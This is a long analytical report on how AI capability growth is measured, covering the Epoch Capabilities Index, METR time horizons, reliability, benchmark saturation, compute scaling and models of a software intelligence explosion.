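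Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with three or fewer scores. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume that ability rises steadily. The index has since grown to more than 50 benchmarks, according to the website Globaia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that scores for small models tend to rest on fewer results because the organization prioritizes testing frontier models.

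The method treats ability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. It still predicts scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. Some errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The method also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly every model scores close to zero on them, where the curve is flat and the scores give little information.

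The shape of the curve also determines how far apart the scores are. *General capability*, a forum post about measuring AI ability, compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain as a rise from 85 to 100. A straight line on an ECI chart therefore shows steady progress only as the ECI defines it.

### Fourteen points a year

Epoch AI gets the current rate of 14 points a year by fitting a line to 13 reasoning models that each set a record on release. They range from o1-mini, which scored 136.6 in September 2024, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026. The rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models comes from a separate line through ten models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

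Reasoning models also brought a one-time jump in scores. On the day o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6. That 4.7-point gap works out to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

Epoch AI's trend uses data from 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so the model's score can be used to test it. Extending the line to 3 September gives 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch AI later gave Astra a score of 166. One model inside such a wide interval is modest evidence against a slowdown, which might have seemed likely after a summer in which no model clearly beat Claude Fable 5.

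It is less clear how fast scores have risen since then. Epoch AI still gave the rate as 14 points a year on 5 November. Globaia puts the current record at 174. The trend line reaches only 168.0 on 12 November, with an interval of 164.5 to 174.1, so a score of 174 would be at the very top of the expected range. But Globaia gives GPT-4's original score as 122, four points below Epoch AI's September figure, so the numbers may come from different editions of the index.

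Epoch AI recalculates all the scores as it adds results, which can change the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in the table published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. In the September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 is ahead by 153.3 to 153.1. The 90% interval for a recent leading model extends about three points in each direction, which is nearly three months of progress at the current rate. The index is therefore better for measuring progress over two years than for deciding which of two rival models is ahead.

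### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, estimated almost the same current rate, about 15 points a year. It dated the acceleration to April 2024 and put the previous rate at about 8 points a year. It used scores going back to December 2021, but Epoch AI cautioned that those from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The newer analysis starts with GPT-4 and separates models by type instead of estimating when the rate changed. If the rate did change in April 2024, it changed five months before the first reasoning model, so reasoning could not be the whole explanation.

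Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for an acceleration more thoroughly, using eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a fixed date. The analysts fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. A curve that only fits quirks in past data does badly on this test.

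They did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. For every measure except WeirdML, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well. The data therefore support a faster pace since 2024 but can't show whether progress is still speeding up.

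On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the scores best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers' reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such limits. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change in the rate of improvement.

*General capability* offers a more sceptical explanation for the agreement between the ECI and time horizons. People design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the 2024 acceleration in both measures could come from a flaw they share. The objection is reasonable because all three series with a break rely heavily on mathematics and programming, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. But models could really have improved faster in those fields without improving faster at everything else, and the WeirdML result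 is consistent with that.

### How METR works out a time horizon

The curve that METR fits to each model's success rates is logistic, the same S-shape that the ECI uses. It can be written as

success rate = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the human time and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Here is an invented model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6:

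| Human time for the task | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

A one-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for an hour or can do everything a person can do in an hour.

METR then fits a line to the logarithms of the record horizons to get the doubling times quoted earlier, which range from 196 days since 2019 to 89 days since 2024. The March 2026 correction only slightly changes the fastest of these rates. Two years at 89 days per doubling is 8.2 doublings. The correction lowered no horizon by more than 20%, and lowering the final value by that much would remove 0.3 of a doubling and lengthen the doubling time to about 93 days (arithmetic).

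Later estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months. Anthropic gave roughly that figure in June 2026, and Globaia repeats it. Doubling every four months is growth of 8×/year, while doubling every 89 days is growth of 17×/year. The correction alone can't explain this difference. The later estimates use different sets of models and sometimes a different success rate, and METR's fit since 2024 is based on few models.

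The ECI provides a rough check, with a more exact conversion than the earlier rule of thumb of 5 points per doubling. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, and fitted the formula

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

On Ho and colleagues' scale, C, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The ECI puts the same models at 130 and 150, so one unit of C is about 24 ECI points. By the paper's formula for converting C to time horizons, a gain of 14 ECI points a year multiplies the horizon by 8.8 each year, which doubles it every 3.8 months. A gain of 6 points a year doubles it every 8.9 months. The 3.8 months agrees well with the later estimates, but it isn't independent of METR's data, because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's horizons. Their own trend of 0.55 units of C a year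 gives a doubling time of 4.1 months by the same formula, although the paper's main text says around 5.

### Why the measurements run out at 16 hours

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at at least 16 hours, the limit of the range METR can measure reliably. Estimating this horizon requires tasks that a model fails about half the time, and METR has few tasks long enough for the newest models to fail that often.

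If β is again 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon at 65%. Even if all 31 of METR's longest tasks took exactly 16 hours, the standard error on each success rate would be about 9 percentage points (arithmetic). A 15-point difference could easily be due to chance, so a doubling of the horizon could go unnoticed.

Longer tasks would extend the range, but they are expensive to write and to time. METR has also reviewed other ways of comparing agents with people. Some tasks have a continuous score, such as how much faster a program runs after the agent has worked on it. For these, a tester can ask how long a person would need to match the agent's score, which gives more information per task than recording only whether the agent passed a threshold. If the agent beats people at every level of effort, no human time matches its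 performance, but a tester can still compare the cost of reaching a given result with the agent and with a person.

### Succeeding half the time and succeeding reliably

A 50% success rate is too low for most work that nobody checks. The logistic formula can be solved for any other success rate p:

horizon at success rate p = h · 2^(−ln(p/(1−p))/β)

For the invented model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6, this gives:

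| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 18 seconds |

The last row extrapolates the curve much too far, since a few faulty tasks would keep any model below 99%. But the table shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. If β stays the same as models improve, the horizons in every row grow at the same rate, so when the 50% horizon doubles, the 80% horizon doubles too.

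The length of tasks that AI can complete seems to be growing at roughly the same rate at 80% reliability as at 50%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, close to the estimates of about four months for the 50% horizon. But the tasks AI can complete reliably look about ten times shorter than those it completes half the time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that coding agents can reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. METR's January table gives a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out shortly before that report.

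Average success also conceals how consistent an agent is. Take two invented agents that both succeed in 60% of attempts. Agent A always succeeds at six tasks in ten and always fails at the rest. Agent B has a 60% chance on every task. With six attempts at each task, the number of runs that METR uses, the results would be (arithmetic):

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
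| Tasks completed in all six attempts | 60% | 5% |
| Tasks completed at least once | 60% | 99.6% |

Agent B is far more useful when a program can easily check the answer, because it can keep trying until it succeeds. Agent A is safer when nobody checks, since its user can learn which tasks to give it. A benchmark that reports only the average would give both agents the same score. If a new version of B became as consistent as A, its users might notice a great improvement even though its score stayed the same.

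Small gains in a success rate near 100% can matter more than large gains in the middle of the range. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step job without an error 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, it does so 95% of the time (0.999⁵⁰). METR therefore suggests counting the "nines" of reliability, −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This gives 1 for 90%, 2 for 99% and 3 for 99.9%, so each tenfold reduction in the error rate adds 1.

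GPT-6 Astra improved much more in reliability than in accuracy over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a knowledge test run by Artificial Analysis (2026), its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher, while its hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92%. The hallucination rate is the share of questions answered wrongly out of all those the model didn't get right. In most of the remaining cases, the model declined to answer. A chart of accuracy would show little of this improvement, which matters to users who need to know when to trust the model.

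### Mathematics, software and computer security

Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for particular fields. These are the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | | 167 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | | |

Astra set the record in mathematics but was 3 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software. It is harder to compare one model's scores across fields. Epoch AI scaled an earlier mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, as on the main index. If the newer indices are scaled the same way, Astra is 20 points above GPT-5 in mathematics and 14 points above it in software. Relative to the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, its gain would then be larger in mathematics. That wouldn't show that Astra is better at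 mathematics than at programming, because the scaling sets GPT-5's score to 150 in both fields.

Tests within a single field can also disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the best for software engineering to date, which conflicts with Epoch AI's software index. Artificial Analysis found that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 56% to 37% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work through a command line, but trailed it by 68% to 72% on another coding test, DeepSWE. The software company Vellum lists nearly tied scores from Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, with Claude Fable 5 at 68.1, Fable 5.1 at 67.2 and Astra at 67.0. Depending on the test, OpenAI's software progress from Sol to Astra was fast, slow or slightly negative.

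In computer security, the estimated pace has changed with almost every update. The UK AI Security Institute first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, known as their time horizon, was doubling every 8 months, or 2.8×/year. It later shortened this to 4.7 months, or 5.9×/year, and the newest models then exceeded that trend too. METR quotes the institute as saying it limited models to 2.5 million tokens because, without the limit, they succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. With a fixed limit, a model that needs fewer tokens for the same work can get a longer horizon, even if its predecessor could complete all the same tasks with more tokens.

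Measuring how many months one group of models is behind another avoids the problem of units. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. On the general index, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, scored 157.3, a level GPT-5.4 Pro had passed about four months earlier (arithmetic from Epoch AI's scores). Open-weight developers may therefore be further behind in security than in general ability, though each comparison rests on one model.

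The largest gaps are in work that relies on sight or physical reasoning. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. If both horizons doubled every four months, visual computer use would be 21 to 27 months behind, by this report's arithmetic. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems still had trouble counting objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

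*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) tries to capture this unevenness by giving each model four scores instead of one. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, models had passed every group of people in the comparison, although according to the analysis this may reflect breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On agentic tasks, the best models were reaching the level of a skilled generalist around the summer of 2026. On fluid intelligence, which covers unfamiliar problems, they had probably passed the average person but not experts. If the trend stays linear, they would pass the top human groups in 2027 and 2028.

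Those dates are uncertain because four of the ten runs of the statistical model settled on a different solution, which moved the dates by anywhere from a few months to years. Splitting the index also makes each score less certain, because fewer test results go into it.

### Why a single benchmark is a poor speedometer

Even if ability rises at a perfectly steady rate, the score on one benchmark doesn't. Suppose that α · (C − D) increases by 1.5 every year, starting from −3:

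| Year | Score | Gain during the year, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.7% | |
| 1 | 18.2% | 13.5 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 31.8 |
| 3 | 81.8% | 31.8 |
| 4 | 95.3% | 13.5 |
| 5 | 98.9% | 3.6 |

The shape of the curve alone could lead an observer to conclude in year 2 that progress had sharply accelerated, and in year 5 that it had almost stopped.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that models have to work out without instructions, shows how fast the middle of the curve can go by. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported these top scores in 2026. The last column, ln(score / (1 − score)), undoes the S-curve (arithmetic):

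| Date | Model | Score | Score with the S-curve undone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

Raw scores rose by about 7 percentage points a month before late July and about 24 a month afterwards, more than three times as fast. In the units of the last column, the rate stayed close to 1 unit a month throughout. Three data points are too few to establish that progress was steady, and scores near zero are imprecise, but the faster rise in raw scores is not evidence that progress actually accelerated.

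Astra's score also depends on its harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it remembers. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing long contexts. OpenAI advertised the higher figure in *GPT-6 Astra*.

Both figures are legitimate. *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's commentary on the results, points out that a score that rises this much with a new adapter measures the complete system, not the model alone. Customers use complete systems, so the higher score may be closer to what they get, but only the standard harness gives a fair comparison for measuring progress. On the scale with the S-curve undone, changing the harness added 6.4 units, more than the 5.8 that separate Astra from the best model of March (arithmetic).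 Comparing March's 0.5% with September's 99.9% would therefore credit the models with progress that came partly from the software around them.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems. By September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6%, but on a new version with 43 problems. In June, Epoch AI had corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. When an answer key is wrong, a model loses marks for the right answer, so correcting the key can raise scores even if the models haven't improved. The jump is far too large for corrections to explain most of it, but a growth rate calculated from these two scores would include the effect of the corrections as well as progress in the models.

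Models soon neared the maximum score on the new version too. Vellum lists OpenAI's published scores as 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. These match 40, 36 and 30 correct answers out of 41, so the scores probably leave out two of the 43 problems. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the tier could no longer separate the best models.

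Single benchmarks also vary in how well they predict other measures of ability. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough data, Ho and colleagues found that the typical one accounted for 62% of the variation in METR's time horizons, while their combined score accounted for 85%. SWE-bench Verified predicted the horizons less accurately than guessing the average every time.

Combining benchmarks doesn't prevent saturation, because the combined score still needs some tests that the best models fail. Near the middle of a 41-problem test, one more correct answer raises a model's estimated position on the S-curve by about 0.1 units. Going from 39 to 40 correct raises it by 0.7, so a single lucky answer or faulty problem matters about seven times as much (arithmetic). A perfect score sets only a minimum for the model's ability.

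## How much capability a given increase in inputs brings

Training compute grows 5× a year and the ECI rises 14 points a year. We can't work out from these rates alone how many points a given increase in compute brings, because developers' methods also improved over the same years. The scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from compute and how much from better methods.

### Scaling laws

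A scaling law is a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. The Chinchilla team's loss formula is one example. If developers enlarge the model and its training text in balance, that formula simplifies to

loss = E + K · C^(−a)

Here C is compute, E is again the unavoidable error, K is a constant and a is a small positive exponent. With an invented exponent of 0.15 and an avoidable error that starts at 1, the results are:

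| Compute | Avoidable error left | Removed by the last tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the remaining avoidable error. The fourth tenfold increase removes about a third as much error as the first but takes 1,000 times as much additional compute. Halving the avoidable error takes about 100 times the compute, or nearly three years of growth at 5× per year.

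Test scores show a similar pattern. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. That works out to an increase from 50% to 69% correct, or from 90% to 95%. The second gain is much smaller in percentage points, but it cuts errors by more than half.

Genewein and colleagues ask whether exponential growth in compute brings linear or exponential growth in ability. Progress will be slow if each new ability takes exponentially more compute, but abilities will grow exponentially if they increase in proportion to compute. They think no definitive answer is possible. Scaling laws have predicted improvements well over a limited range, but some have broken down.

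The gain from a given increase in inputs depends partly on the scale used to measure ability. In the formula Ho and colleagues use, if methods don't change, multiplying compute by the same factor every year adds the same number of ECI points every year. A straight line on the ECI therefore doesn't show that progress is slowing.

A straight line on the ECI doesn't prove that progress is steady, because the line would curve on another scale. With Ho and colleagues' average slope, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 ECI points. Under their formula for converting ability to time horizons, the same gain makes the horizon 4.2 times as long (our calculation). The improvement sounds modest in ECI points and large in time horizons.

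### ECI points per tenfold increase in compute

If compute alone were responsible for the gain of 14 ECI points a year, each tenfold increase in training compute would bring 20 points, since compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The 4× to 6× interval for annual compute growth gives a range of 18 to 23 points.

Compute was almost certainly not the only cause of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-4 scored 126 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150, according to Epoch AI. Most of the best models released in between used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-5 did too, the score rose by at least 50 points per tenfold increase in compute, which seems too much for compute alone to explain.

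Comparing models of different sizes from the same family gives a better idea of what compute does by itself, because the developer used much the same recipe for all of them. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and assumes that the models in each pair trained on the same amount of text, so that compute grows in proportion to parameters (the last two columns are arithmetic):

| Models compared | Increase in compute | Gain in ECI points | Points per tenfold increase |
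| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 10× | 15.2 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 to 32 billion | 10.7× | 12.0 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 8.8× | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 5.8× | 3.5 | 5 |

All four results are below 20. Based on these results, input growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year would account for 3 to 11 of the 14 points that the frontier gains each year, and better methods would account for the rest. With the average slope from Ho and colleagues, input growth would account for about 6 points.

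The lowest result comes from the largest models, which are the closest to the frontier. That could mean compute helps less at larger scales, but Meta also made the model larger without adding training text, and a developer who increased both would probably gain more. The small models' scores are also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 89 to 105 for the smallest Llama 2 model.

If compute grew steadily at 5×/year, it also can't explain why ECI scores began to rise faster in 2024. The spread of reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate explanation. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October of that year. The evidence for the break isn't conclusive, though. The increase Ho and colleagues measured fell just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. When they tried their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected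 one 38% of the time on average.

### Time horizons compared with compute

Growth in time horizons is easier to compare with compute, because both are multiples. Dividing the logarithm of one growth factor by the logarithm of the other shows how many times the horizon doubles while compute doubles once. The table uses the three rates from METR and compute growth of 5×/year (last two columns are arithmetic):

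| Models released | Growth of the 50% horizon | Horizon doublings per compute doubling | Horizon growth per tenfold compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 3.6×/year | 0.8 | 6× |
| Since 2023 | 6.9×/year | 1.2 | 16× |
| Since 2024 | 17×/year | 1.8 | 58× |

The horizon has therefore grown faster or slower than compute, depending on the starting date. A fairer comparison would use a separate compute growth rate for each period. Record training compute grew about 3.9× per year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, and using that rate would raise the last two ratios to 1.4 and 2.1.

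The fastest rate may not last, partly because reinforcement learning started from a small base. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts the recent pace with about 3×/year before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. If so, the 58× in the last row includes a one-time gain, and the next tenfold increase in compute will bring less.

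### Separating compute from better methods

Even a perfect record of compute and scores at the frontier couldn't divide the credit. Suppose compute grows 0.7 orders of magnitude every year and methods also improve at a constant rate. An index that rises 14 points a year would then fit all of these explanations equally well (arithmetic):

| Points per tenfold compute | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from methods | Total |
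| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 14 |

To separate the effects of the two causes, researchers need cases where one changes and the other doesn't, since more years of the same growth would only extend the same straight lines. Model families provide such cases, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses them to study time horizons.

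They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. For Llama, they ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. For Qwen, they inferred the horizons from other benchmarks. With compute and horizon both on logarithmic scales, a single slope for both families accounted for 91% of the variation. This rose to 95% when they replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error.

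The slope was 0.454, so doubling compute makes the horizon 1.37 times as long and multiplying compute by ten makes it 2.8 times as long (arithmetic). This is less than the 4.2 times implied by Ho and colleagues' results. Whitfill and colleagues then solved for the improvement in methods that would explain the rest of the growth:

growth from methods = (growth of the horizon / 0.454) − growth of compute

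These growth rates are in natural logarithms, so the effects of compute and methods add. The estimate for methods was 1.27 a year, or an improvement of about 3.5× a year. The 95% interval is 0.67 to 3.61, or roughly 2× to 37× a year.

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, later used this result in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) to estimate how much methods contribute to growth in time horizons. Tadepalli compares the 1.27 with 1.50, the logarithm of the 4.5× annual growth in compute. On this calculation, methods account for 1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50) = 46% of the growth, with a range of 31% to 71%. Ho and colleagues' figures give methods a similar share of growth in general ability, 52%.

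These shares apply to the long trend. Repeating Whitfill and colleagues' calculation for METR's three periods, with compute growth of 5×/year, gives very different answers (arithmetic):

| Models released | Implied improvement in methods | Share of horizon growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 3.4×/year | 43% |
| Since 2023 | 14×/year | 62% |
| Since 2024 | about 100×/year | 74% |

A hundredfold yearly improvement in methods is far above any of the main estimates of algorithmic efficiency. The figure includes all progress that compute doesn't explain, including progress from longer reasoning, better agent software and training aimed at the kinds of tasks METR uses. It also depends on the untested assumption that the slope from two older model families applies to newer reasoning models.

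The calculation also counts any compute growth that the estimates miss as improvement in methods. This is a real risk because Epoch AI has much less compute data for closed models, especially recent ones, and closed models set most of the records. If compute had actually grown 8× a year since 2019, the implied improvement in methods would fall from 3.4× to 2.1× a year (arithmetic).

Mertens and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing many models released at about the same time. They attribute a larger share of performance to compute, at 77% for the best model in their first period and 88% for the best model in their last. In their analysis, the increase in compute could account for the entire improvement at the frontier, but the size of that increase depends on the doubtful estimate for GPT-4.5 discussed earlier.

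Across all 809 models in the study, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Differences between developers explained about 14% and general progress over time at most 10%, while nearly half of the variation was specific to the individual model. A model's compute is therefore a poor guide to its score, even if the models at the frontier got there mainly by using more of it. Methods seem to matter a little more in mathematics. On MATH Level 5, shared progress was worth an 11-fold increase in compute, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro.

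### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues argue that the 46% of horizon growth attributed to methods would not continue if compute stopped growing, because researchers need compute to run experiments and learn which ideas work.

Their model of this process is a standard one from the economics of innovation:

growth of methods ∝ E^λ / A^β

A is the quality of the methods and E is the compute used for experiments. The A^β in the denominator means ideas get harder to find as methods improve. If E grows at a constant rate, A's growth rate eventually settles at λ/β times that rate. Experiments and training runs are both part of a company's research budget, so if compute growth slows equally for both, growth from compute and growth from methods fall by the same proportion.

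For example, suppose compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, from 5× to about 2.2× (√5) per year. Horizon growth would then fall from 3.6× to about 1.9× (√3.6) per year, and the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 196 days to 392.

Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the improvements that help most in large models also take the most compute to discover and test. The retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are consistent with this, since most of the efficiency gain they measured appeared only in large training runs.

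Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, as reported by the technology publication The Information. Under those plans, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. An AI model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% success on month-long tasks, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown.

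The forecast is mainly an illustration. The past compute figures are for OpenAI alone, and the researchers converted dollars into FLOP by guessing which chips the company had used and how heavily. The data from Llama and Qwen also level off slightly among the largest models. This matters because the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven when the researchers allowed the benefit of compute to shrink with scale.

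The model's central assumption is that experiments need compute much more than they need people. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The basic model does not account for AI systems speeding up research by doing the researchers' work, and they say it would no longer apply if that happened on a large scale.

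### Research tasks, efficiency and staff

Tadepalli's paper is about whether AI systems, by doing more and more of the research, could keep AI progress accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Economists and forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

In the model, AI research is a large set of tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of compute. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another.

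If AI could do half of the tasks in a laboratory with 100 researchers, unlimited AI labour on those tasks would raise output to at most 5.9 times what the researchers produce alone, under Tadepalli's baseline settings. The limit exists because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times (arithmetic). Output also can't exceed the combined labour of the researchers and the AI. If the laboratory's chips supply the equivalent of only 200 researchers, output can at most triple, however many tasks AI can do.

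Both capability and efficiency therefore have to improve quickly. Tadepalli compares the improvement in each with the growth in research staff. Each comparison gives a ratio of logarithms, like the one between horizons and compute. An efficiency ratio of 2 would mean efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of research effort. Progress can sustain itself only if both ratios are above 1, because ideas get harder to find and each round of progress has to make possible a next round that takes more effort.

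For efficiency, the baseline is growth of about 2.5×/year. Research staff grow about 2.4×/year. In logarithms, the ratio is

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only overall shares. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. People are then left with the share of research hours that goes to longer tasks.

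He also assumes that task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of work in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k). With k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work that remains. Using the horizon growth since 2023, of which he credits 46% to better methods, the share of work that only people can do shrinks at a logarithmic rate of

1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 = 1.16 a year

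That is a 3.2-fold reduction each year. Dividing by staff growth gives a ratio of only about 1.35 (arithmetic). Tadepalli then divides by 0.39 to account for how strongly the remaining human tasks limit total output, which gives a capability ratio of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22).

Tadepalli drew each input at random from a range of plausible values 200,000 times, and the median capability ratio was 2.01, lower than the 3.45 above. The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the draws, but he warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency grows accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

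The finding that efficiency is the weaker side seems more reliable than either ratio, because an error in staff growth changes both in the same proportion and can't change their order. Whether efficiency is above 1 depends heavily on the staff figure. The source for OpenAI's faster growth in the table is Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and the lower OpenAI figure is the one that Whitfill and colleagues used (the last column is arithmetic):

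| Measure of research effort | Growth | Efficiency ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.23×/year | 4.4 |
| OpenAI staff, lower figure | 1.6×/year | 2.0 |
| OpenAI staff since late 2022 | 2.3×/year | 1.1 |
| Staff of AI laboratories since late 2022 | 2.4×/year | 1.05 |
| Staff combined with compute for experiments | 3.2×/year | 0.8 |

Headcount is also a crude measure of research effort, since a company that starts selling products hires many people who do no research. If research staff grew more slowly than total staff, the true ratios are higher.

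The efficiency figure is just as debatable. Half of its weight comes from Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3.2× per year for the best-value open-weight models. In the same study's sample of all open-weight models, prices fell more slowly than would be expected from hardware improvements alone, which would leave no growth in efficiency. Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

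The capability side depends on very few long tasks. Tadepalli estimated k from 96 METR tasks with human timings, only 15 of which took longer than four hours. Including all tasks over one hour lowers k from 1.31 to 0.52 and the capability ratio from 3.45 to about 1.4 (arithmetic). The distribution also has to hold for tasks much longer than those in the data, since the longest took 18.5 hours and many research projects take months.

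The 46% share doesn't fit the calculation well either, because Tadepalli applied it to horizon growth since 2023, while Whitfill and colleagues estimated it for the slower trend since 2019. The 62% share calculated above for the later period would raise the capability ratio to about 4.6. But in Tadepalli's calculation, growth from better methods continues without more compute, while in Whitfill and colleagues' model it slows when compute growth slows. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, the capability ratio is too high. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could be one of the main obstacles to an intelligence explosion.

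### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Both papers measure how hard a task is for a machine by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original study, a blogger objects that METR tests people and models under different conditions, since only people have an eight-hour limit. METR also times only the people who succeed, so its figures leave out everyone who gave up or ran out of time.

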